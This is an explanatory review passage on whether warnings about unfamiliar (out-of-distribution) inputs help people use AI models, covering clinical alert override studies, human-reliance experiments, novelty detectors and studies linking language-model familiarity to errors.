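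The threshold is less certain than the rule suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). They found no statistically reliable relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid, so the evidence doesn't support a minimum PPV.

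Reliability is also a poor guide when errors are rare, because it counts every case in which the detector correctly gives no warning. In the X-ray example, the weaker detector correctly warns about 108 wrong outputs and correctly gives no warning for about 8,332 right ones. Its reliability is therefore 84%, well above the threshold, although 83% of its warnings are needless. A detector that never gave a warning would score 88.5%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool met their 65% criterion when they counted all the cases in which it correctly gave no warning, but failed when they counted none of them.

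Experiments have also produced conflicting results on how harmful false alarms are. Schuler reports that Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that people did worse at a simultaneous tracking task with an aid that was 60% reliable and made only false-alarm errors than with no aid. But in Wickens and Colcombe's (2007) *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed better with an aid that had four false alarms for every miss than with one that had equal numbers of each. Wickens and Colcombe also note that people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

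### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and doctors can override the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Earlier studies it cites found override rates from 58% to 96%.

High override rates don't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention, because many alerts should be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are overriding the right alerts. If about 7%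 of alerts matter, doctors who override 92% could be overriding only irrelevant alerts, or they could be overriding every relevant one.

Override rates also vary with what doctors know about the patient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), software warned doctors that a patient's genes might affect how the body handles a common type of painkiller. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such drugs before and, by subtraction, about 4% for the rest. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again. In an emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, which also suggests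 that they used some judgement.

Override rates can also be low. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports rates of 22% to 29% across 46,212 alerts in Saudi Arabia. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

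A novelty warning with a PPV of 17% would point to a problem more often than the reviewed drug alerts did. But a drug alert identifies a specific danger, which a doctor can often dismiss using what she already knows. A novelty warning doesn't show what might be wrong with the output, so she would have less information when deciding whether to override the warning.

### Is silence reassuring?

In the example, an output without a warning is right 88.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% if there were no detector. The absence of a warning should therefore hardly change a doctor's confidence, but experiments suggest that people do rely on it.

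In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a green light meant that the system had found no fault. When at least 86% of the green lights were correct, every participant accepted at least 90% of them. Participants were more careful when they could check. They checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct and about 40% when 93% were correct. When they also had an extra task, they checked only about 9% at the 93% level. Even when 28% of green lights were wrong, participants with the extra task checked only about 30% of them.

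Reliance can also grow with experience. In the first quarter of Schuler's experiment, 12 of the 125 participants accepted at least 90% of the aid's all-clear reports without checking, and in the last quarter 45 did. Some of this increase was probably justified, because between 75% and 96% of the reports were correct and participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, which doctors usually don't.

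Both experiments used an explicit all-clear, and users may find the absence of a warning less reassuring. Even a small effect could matter, though, because 1,042 of the example's 1,150 errors come without a warning. Suppose that doctors without the detector would catch 20% of all errors, or 230. With it, they correct all 108 flagged errors but check other cases less carefully and catch only 10% of the remaining errors, or about 104. The total is 212 errors, 18 fewer than without the detector.

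## What do people do when told that an input is unfamiliar?

How much a warning can help depends partly on what people do without one. Some experiments have found that people already rely less on a model when an input is unfamiliar, so a warning would add little. Others have found that people rely on it as much as usual, or more, which a warning could help correct.

### Behaviour without a warning

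In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked crowdworkers to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions an online biography described. In most cases, the crowdworkers had some help from a simple model.

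The models for defendants were trained only on people aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. The biography model was trained only on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases with no warning about which were unfamiliar. A sixth of them worked without the model's help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

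| Task | Model, familiar | Model, unfamiliar | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest or missed court date | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

All three models did worse on unfamiliar cases. Compared with accepting every answer, ignoring the model on those cases would have raised accuracy by about one point in the first task, but lowered it by 1.6 points in the second and 8.2 points in the third. A model can get worse on unfamiliar inputs and still be more accurate than its users. A warning that leads people to ignore such a model lowers accuracy, even if the input really is unfamiliar.

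Participants' answers matched the model's about 10 percentage points less often for young defendants than for older ones. In the first task, they also agreed less often with the model's wrong predictions about young defendants. The researchers suggest that people seem to recognise when the model is more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions and so couldn't have distrusted them. At least part of the drop must therefore come from people and the model judging young defendants differently.

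With biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, usually by less than two points. The researchers suggest that the short texts left people unsure, so they relied on the model. People working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, so if this explanation is right, those who deferred to the model lacked confidence rather than ability.

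Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it did worse. One possible reason is that an input that is unusual for a model may also be unusual for its user, who then has less confidence in her own answer. People can't be counted on to become more careful by themselves, so a warning could help.

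### Correcting a number

When a model predicts a number, people can adjust its prediction by a little or a lot. Suppose a model predicts how many tubs of ice cream a shop will sell in a day, and was trained on days between 10 and 30 degrees. Its predictions are 2 tubs too low on days in that range and 20 tubs too low on days of 38 degrees. The shopkeeper should add 2 tubs on the milder days and 20 on the hot ones. If she adds 11 every day, she is always off by 9.

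*Warnings and Endorsements* (DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments on naïve adjusting, in which people don't vary their adjustments to a model's predictions enough between inliers (data like the training set) and outliers (other data). In one experiment, some participants saw a mixture of the two, while others saw only inliers or only outliers. Participants who saw the mixture adjusted naïvely, and on average they were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Those who saw only outliers did much better, so the main difficulty was apparently switching between the two kinds, not correcting the model on outliers.

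In another experiment, the researchers added messages stating that an input's feature values were outliers (a warning) or inliers (an endorsement). Warnings reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. A 35% reduction would cut the shopkeeper's error from 9 tubs to about 6, as if she had learned to add 8 tubs on ordinary days and 14 on hot ones.

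It is a little surprising that endorsements helped people who already had warnings. If every outlier gets a warning, an input without one must be an inlier, so the endorsement contains no new information. Yet if the two messages had worked independently of each other, their combined reduction would have been

$$1 - 0.65 \times 0.72 = 53\%,$$

which is only slightly more than the 49% that the researchers measured. People apparently don't draw the full conclusion from the absence of a warning and benefit from an explicit statement. But an endorsement is only as good as the detector behind it. In the earlier hospital example, 11.1% of the outputs without a warning were wrong, and endorsing those inputs could make doctors check them less.

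Even together, the two messages probably didn't fully solve the problem. If participants without messages were as far off in the second experiment as in the first, participants who saw both messages were still 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of input.

The third experiment used what the researchers call fringeliers, inputs with features just outside the range of the training data, such as a day of 31 degrees. Warnings and endorsements still helped. This is a useful check because a real system needs a cut-off, and some inputs will fall just beyond it.

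The study didn't test a novelty detector, though. Its messages depended on feature values, which have known ranges in the training data, so software can establish with certainty that 31 degrees is outside a range of 10 to 30. A learned detector would probably give 31 degrees almost the same novelty score as 30, and such detectors miss near-OOD inputs most often. The outliers in the experiments also called for larger corrections than the inliers. Because the warnings were right about novelty and novelty was a good guide to error, two of the three conditions for a useful warning were already met. The study tested only whether a warned user decides better.

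### How much weight to give a model

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes a related reason why people adjust too uniformly. When people have both their own estimate $h$ and an algorithm's estimate $a$, they tend to combine them as

$$\hat y = w\,a + (1-w)\,h$$

and keep the weight $w$ the same from case to case. They then follow the algorithm too closely when they know something valuable that it doesn't, and not closely enough when they don't.

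An invented example shows how much a warning could help such a person. Suppose that her errors and the algorithm's are independent and average out to zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_a$. The best weight for the algorithm is then

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_h^2}.$$

If $\sigma_h$ is always 2, while $\sigma_a$ is 1 on familiar inputs and 4 on unfamiliar ones, the best weight is 0.8 on familiar inputs and 0.2 on unfamiliar ones. The table gives the average squared error for different weights.

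| Weight for the algorithm | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0 (ignore it) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A person who always gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.5 has an average squared error 56% higher than necessary on both kinds of input. A reliable warning would let her use 0.8 on familiar inputs and 0.2 on unfamiliar ones. The algorithm's typical error on unfamiliar inputs is twice as large as hers, but she still shouldn't ignore it there, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. A doctor who has to report pneumonia as either present or absent can't average two diagnoses this way.

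### Physicians and X-rays of children

Of the researchers covered here, only Radensky and colleagues showed clinicians a warning about an unfamiliar input. Four radiologists and four other physicians looked at the same 26 chest X-rays, each shown with a program's prediction and its confidence. For the unfamiliar inputs, the researchers chose X-rays with large black borders that looked like children's, and a nurse confirmed the resemblance. They put an alert on only some of these, without using a detector. The alert appeared with both a right and a wrong prediction, so it wasn't a reliable sign of an error.

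All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts in a future system, and three of them said the alerts had improved how they used the program. Only one of the four radiologists agreed with either statement. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the program and so have more use for a sign that it is unreliable. Radiologists may also be better at noticing for themselves that an X-ray looks like a child's.

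Four of the eight participants said they disregarded the program's prediction because of the alert. One found it useful to know that the model's training data included few children. Another thought the confidence figure was enough, one called the alert "more of a nuisance than anything", and one had to reread it several times to understand it. The three participants who knew most about AI liked the alert best, which suggests that fully understanding it required knowing why training data matter.

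No participant described the typical training images in the longer version of the alert as useful, although three thought the images might help junior doctors or help with rarer diseases. The researchers asked six participants whether they would want a prediction when the program was less reliable than usual. Two would not, and the other four wanted one in at least some situations.

Eight people's opinions can't establish whether the alert improves diagnosis. In a follow-up, the researchers measured the accuracy of 33 radiologists, but they tested only alerts for unusually high or low confidence, so the novelty alert's effect on accuracy remains unmeasured. The alerts they did test improved neither the radiologists' accuracy nor their experience.

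The follow-up suggests that people's wish for an alert is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Seven of the eight physicians in the first study had wanted the high-confidence alert, making it the most popular. Liu, Lai and Tan found something similar when they let participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In both defendant tasks, participants considered this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it didn't make them more accurate.

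### A score computed by real detectors

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) rescaled the output of real novelty detectors into a "confidence score" for users, which runs from 0 for the most unfamiliar inputs to 100 for the most familiar. They worked with three models, which classify skin lesions from photos, lung sounds from recordings, and Parkinson's disease from movement data. An input whose novelty score is below the usual threshold, as it is for 95% of familiar inputs, gets a confidence score of at least 90.

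They showed 192 members of the public simulated results from these models, with and without the score. The participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it. High scores increased trust more than low scores reduced it. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, the effect on trust was 0.475 for high scores and 0.317 for low ones. The effect on willingness to make a decision was smaller, at 0.200 for high scores and 0.158 for low ones.

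That would be harmless if only suitable inputs got high scores. But the researchers also tested their detectors on data that resembled the training data but came from another source. The table combines the Mahalanobis score's results on that data with the rule for converting novelty into a score out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, similar data from another source | Share of the latter that would score at least 90 |
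|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92% | 74% | 90% |
| Lung sounds | 79% | 2% | 54% |
| Parkinson's disease | 82% | 27% | 2% |

The detector worked well for the movement data. For the skin photos, nine in ten users would have seen a score of 90 or more, although the model's accuracy had dropped by 18 percentage points. More than half of the lung recordings would also have scored at least 90, although the model labeled only 2% of them correctly. That is far below what guessing among four labels would achieve, so the two collections may label their sounds differently. Either way, users would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The detector caught nearly all the far-OOD inputs, such as photos of faces given to the skin model, but a person would need little help to recognize those.

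The study measured what participants said they would do, not whether their decisions were right. The data weren't their own, and their decisions had no consequences. The researchers told them that every model was 90% accurate, which was sensible for a fair comparison but may have made the high scores more persuasive.

Participants learned something about which inputs suit a model. After seeing a series of examples, they had to pick the ones from a set of five that would get high scores. The researchers compared each selection with the correct one by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data, where 1 is a perfect match. A person who can recognise a bad photo can take a better one, which may help more than doubting the result.

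### Telling people about the model in advance

Developers could instead describe the model's limits and leave users to judge which inputs fall outside them. Radensky and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Suresh and others that gave participants information about a model's training data. When the input was abnormal, this information made participants less likely to follow incorrect recommendations, but it didn't make their answers more accurate.

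Both results can be true at once, because participants may have replaced the model's wrong answers with wrong answers of their own, or may have rejected more of its right answers too. In the hospital example, rejecting right answers could easily cancel the gain. Of the weaker detector's 625 warnings, about 108 were for wrong outputs and 517 for right ones. If the program can answer only "yes" or "no", overturning an output corrects it if it was wrong and creates an error if it was right. Doctors who overturned half of the flagged wrong outputs and a tenth of the flagged right ones would correct 54 errors and create 52. They would follow far fewer incorrect recommendations but be barely more accurate.

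Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had more success when they instead told people how well a model performs on particular groups of inputs. In experiments with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and photos of birds, these descriptions could make people more accurate. They helped people spot the model's failures and made them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

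A description of this kind addresses whether the output is likely to be right, which people would have to work out for themselves from a description of the training data. But to write one, a developer has to measure the model's accuracy on the group in question, which requires labeled examples. A hospital that had tested its program on children's X-rays could tell doctors how often the program misreads them, but it couldn't do so for a kind of patient that nobody had thought to test.

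People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for a model that detects abusive comments. The model could report a comment only if it contained one of the keywords. This increased the share of reported comments that were abusive. When the model had learned from the same kind of comments it was checking, combining it with the keywords worked better than using either alone. When it had learned from a different source, the rules still improved it, but reporting every comment that contained a keyword worked better.

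General training is harder to evaluate. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied whether lessons about machine learning change how laypeople use models. A short lesson on a particular model doesn't necessarily help. In the two defendant tasks of Liu, Lai and Tan, participants who first worked through six examples highlighting what drove the model's predictions were no more accurate than those who didn't.

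### Why the results differ

*Warnings and Endorsements* reports the clearest benefit. People in that study could correct a numerical output themselves, so even a small correction in the right direction counted as an improvement. Someone who overturns a diagnosis has to be right, which requires some source of knowledge other than the model. The crowdworkers who judged young defendants had little such knowledge. Working alone, they were right 55% or 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even a perfect warning could hardly have helped them.

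This is a problem for the alert that Radensky and colleagues tested. Non-radiologist physicians wanted it most, but they depend more on the program and are presumably less able to make a good reading of their own. The alert would be most useful to them if it led to another step, such as asking a radiologist. Similarly, a patient using a skin app can't diagnose a lesion, but she can retake the photo in better light.

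The content of the warning probably matters as well. A shopkeeper who learns that 38 degrees is outside the range of the model's training data can work out that the model will underestimate her sales. A doctor who learns only that an X-ray is anomalous doesn't know whether to suspect the heart, the lungs or nothing at all. Most detectors reduce an input to a single number, so they can't identify the unusual feature without further work. None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming that feature, which would require showing people the same inputs and flags but naming the feature in only some of the warnings.

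The experiments also differ in how accurate their warnings were, and none of them both used a real detector and measured people's accuracy. The ice cream example suggests why it matters to do both. Suppose the shopkeeper has learned from reliable warnings to add 14 tubs on flagged days and 8 on the others. She then switches to a detector that flags 30% of hot days and 5% of ordinary ones, and keeps her habits. On ordinary days, her average error is about 6 tubs, compared with 9 without warnings. But on the hot days that the detector misses, she adds 8 tubs when she should add 20, and is off by 12. Her average error on hot days rises to about 10 tubs, so she does worse on those days than she did without warnings, even though the warnings were meant for them.

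## Can novelty be measured for language models, and does it predict their errors?

The shopkeeper can check whether 38 degrees is outside a range of 10 to 30, but nobody can do the same for a question to a chatbot. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and developers usually don't publish the collection. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models judge statements about familiar and unfamiliar things that don't exist. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they estimated familiarity by treating entities from literature and other media as familiar and ones they had invented as unfamiliar.

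Even with the full training text, it would be hard to decide which part of a prompt has to be familiar. "Wot is teh capitol of Frannce" is an unusual string, but the question is common. "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" is an ordinary sentence, but Wilson Brown is a made-up basketball player used as an example in *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). Addition is a familiar task, but a request to add two long numbers may contain a pair that nobody has written down before.

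Open-ended answers also weaken the best argument for novelty warnings, that a classifier is always wrong about a new class. A language model can give any answer, including "I don't know", so an unfamiliar question doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models have no fixed list of categories, so a developer can't define an unfamiliar image as one that falls outside the list.

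### Perplexity and distance

The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. For a prompt of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

If a prompt has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, the same as if each had a probability of 0.1. Perplexity is a form of likelihood, so it can fail as likelihood does in image models. It also depends on wording. The misspelled question about France would probably get a higher perplexity than the question about Wilson Brown, though the model is more likely to answer the first one correctly.

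A developer can also compute the perplexity of the model's output, which is the text equivalent of MSP. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on two models that predate current chatbots, a news summariser trained on BBC articles and an English-to-French translator. The summariser sometimes failed badly on another publisher's articles, producing only "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of some CNN articles.

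The researchers compared perplexity with a distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. They averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in an input to get a single vector $z$, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the training inputs. They then subtracted the distance from a broad collection of web text:

$$S(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{training}}(z) - \text{MD}_{\text{web}}(z).$$

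This follows the same reasoning as the likelihood ratio with a background model. A high score means the input is closer to general web text than to BBC news. The table gives AUROCs for separating other texts from BBC articles.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of the summary | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
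| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Relative distance was much better at finding unfamiliar texts, but it did not distinguish good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. The researchers had people rate the summaries, then used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely each score's ranking matched the ratings. $\tau$ is 1 if the score and the ratings put every pair of summaries in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the order is always reversed.

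| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the article | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| All three combined | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Among BBC articles, the relative distance of the article is almost unrelated to summary quality. It does better on the mixed set largely because the summariser was worse at some sources than others, and the distance identifies the source. GRAM showed the same pattern on images. Perplexity had the opposite weakness, as its $\tau$ fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on casual dialogues. A combination of the scores worked best on the mixed set, and the researchers used it for selective generation, in which the system withholds the worst-scoring outputs.

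Relative distance would be hard to use with a general chatbot, because the score contrasts a narrow training set with web text. If the training set is mostly web text, the two distances will be nearly equal for any input and the score will be close to zero. A developer could compare prompts with the smaller set of examples used to turn the model into a chatbot, but a prompt far from those examples may still be close to something in the original training text.

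Scores based on uncertainty can fail even when the training set is narrow and known. Li and colleagues tested BART, an earlier language model, after it had been trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and it was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. They then gave it pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pairs, more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs also passed as familiar. A score that ignored the input would pass 95% of any dataset, so these scores were no better than chance on SNLI and barely better on QNLI.

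The misses matter more for QNLI than for SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART could still give a right answer. QNLI is a different task that pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer, so a confident label from BART could easily mislead a user.

### How often the subject appears in the training data

A model should be more accurate about people and places that its training text mentions often. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites two studies from 2023 that support this. Mallen and others found that models recall facts better about popular subjects, and Kandpal and others found that models have difficulty learning facts that few documents support. A developer with access to the training text could count how many documents mention a subject and warn the user when there are few, but anyone without access has to rely on a substitute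 for that count.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether fame explains errors in current models. Each question has two scientists as candidate answers, and they scored each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of wrong answers for two of the models, with "high" and "low" marking the setting used.

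| Model | Neither scientist in the top 1% for fame | At least one in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, high | 10.87% | 5.11% |
| DeepSeek, low | 38.36% | 27.80% |

All eight model settings in this test made fewer errors when a question involved a very famous scientist, so fame helps predict errors, but it is a weak basis for a warning. If the GPT model warned users whenever neither scientist was in the top 1%, 89% of its warnings would be needless. Under the same rule, DeepSeek users would see no warning on questions about very famous scientists, although more than a quarter of those answers would be wrong.

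*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports that, for every model setting, errors were less frequent when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For a Claude model, the error rate was 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% otherwise. If the models simply favoured famous names, they should have made more errors in those cases. A model may know enough about a famous scientist to rule him out.

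Language is another rough indication of how much relevant text a model has seen. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 facts, divided equally among three tiers of languages, presumably ordered from well-documented to poorly documented. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) gave wrong answers to 22.4% of the questions it attempted in the first tier, 35.7% in the second and 44.1% in the third. Qwen-2.5-72B had slightly higher rates and the same pattern. Warning users about every third-tier answer would have flagged about a third of GPT-4o's answers, most of them correct, and covered about 43% of its errors. Flagging a random third of its answers would have covered 33%.

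### Features for known and unknown names

A developer who can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, doesn't need to count documents. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of recognition in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations at one point in the model as a weighted sum of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

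The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they then computed how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in a group that activate the feature. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They selected the features whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest, so that a feature for unknown players alone wouldn't qualify. The "unknown" feature they found is active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan". It was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the model's training ended.

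Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature seems to reduce the attention that later parts of the model give to the name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts about the subject.

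The researchers defined "unknown" by the model's wrong answers, so this result doesn't show that novelty predicts errors. They tested error prediction separately, using questions that a chat version of Gemma had answered rightly or wrongly instead of declining. The feature that best separated wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732, was a different one. In ordinary text it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent uncertainty in general rather than the novelty of a name.

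Recognising a name can also cause errors. Lindsey and others (2025), cited by Brzezinka, traced this in the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In this model, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar names, and when the experimenters suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This is a single example, but it shows how a familiar name can prevent an appropriate refusal.

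Brzezinka measured recognition and accuracy on the same names. He used four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, and asked each one about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each of four kinds: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the model produced any of its answer, he measured whether its activity was concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. One of his two measures was the inverse participation ratio, whose standard form is

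$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^4}{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. With four neurons, the ratio is 1 if only one is active and 0.25 if all four are equally active.

The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model and for every kind of name. It separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly. Strict grading required all five of a model's answers to be free of factual errors, while lenient grading allowed omissions and cut-off answers.

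| Model | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly, but none of its answers about them were fully correct under the strict grading. Many of its errors were invented achievements attached to real people, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than a simple uncertainty score. A classifier trained on the largest model's activations reached 0.93, but Brzezinka calls that result suggestive because it came from a few dozen names and did not hold across models. The paper is a single-author preprint.

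A recognition score could still be useful for invented names, because any direct answer about a person who doesn't exist is wrong. How much it helps depends on what people ask. Suppose one question in ten is about an obscure or invented athlete, and the largest model gets them all wrong. With the lenient grading, the model's error rate on famous athletes is 9 in 42, so a perfect recognition score would flag about 34% of all its errors. With the strict grading, it would flag 17%.

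### Questions about images

OODBench tests vision-language models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does this image contain a bicycle?" The objects are common ones in street scenes and everyday photos. Lin and colleagues count an object as unfamiliar when it is a minor part of the scene or looks unusual. They found such cases by using two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. They called a case "simple" if only one model rated the match as poor and "hard" if both did.

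| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar, simple | Unfamiliar, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so these are large drops in accuracy, but they don't establish that novelty caused the errors. The researchers selected cases that were difficult for two other models, and a small bicycle behind a parked car is hard to see no matter how many bicycles appear in the training data. For open models, they compared the cases with training data and found very little overlap. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they inferred from the drop in accuracy that the images were unfamiliar, so the drop can't also be evidence that unfamiliar images cause errors.

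Other results in the benchmark suggest that the task matters at least as much as the image. When GPT-4o also had to count the objects, it was right in 48% of familiar cases and 36% of hard ones. Its accuracy fell more when the question changed from "is there one?" to "how many?" than when the cases changed from familiar to hard. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Asking Gemini to work step by step raised its accuracy on the hard cases from 63.54% to 73.45%, although the images were as unfamiliar as before. The same instruction made GPT-4o less accurate, even on familiar cases.

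### Familiar questions with wrong answers, and the reverse

Common misconceptions are the clearest case of a familiar question with a wrong answer. Many web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that has learned the myth could repeat it when asked a question with ordinary wording, a common subject and low perplexity, so none of these measures would trigger a warning. More training text of the same kind would make the question more familiar and might make the wrong answer more likely. Hu and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model may have the information it needs but follows a strong association from its training to an answer that the prompt rules out.

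Models can also produce good outputs from unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues gave their translation model legal texts, which came from a different source than its training data. Its translations of these texts were among its best, probably because the texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. A perfect novelty detector would still have flagged every legal text. The relative distance would have triggered few of these needless warnings because it failed to detect the novelty. Its AUROC was 0.389, which means it usually scored the legal texts as more familiar than new texts from the training source.

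There appears to be no public record of a deployed assistant warning users because a prompt is unlike its training data. The closest practice is training a model to decline questions about things it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 did this, but the results vary widely between models and subjects. One small Gemma model declined almost every question about basketball players. The four Bielik models declined twice and gave 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist.

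## What could trigger a better warning?

A novelty score misses errors on familiar inputs, and a confidence score misses errors on new classes when the classifier is confident. A developer can combine the two scores or base the warning on something else, such as the model's past errors or the kinds of input it is meant for.

### Two scores instead of one

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues propose giving each input a novelty score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold. An output passes only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough. The software can record which threshold an input failed, so a warning could distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar but difficult one.

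To grade a pair of scores, let $A$ be the number of outputs that pass, $T$ the number of these that are right and come from familiar inputs, and $N_f$ the number of familiar inputs in the test. The F1 score combines $T/A$, the share of passing outputs that are right, with $T/N_f$, the share of familiar inputs that pass with a right output:

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A + N_f}.$$

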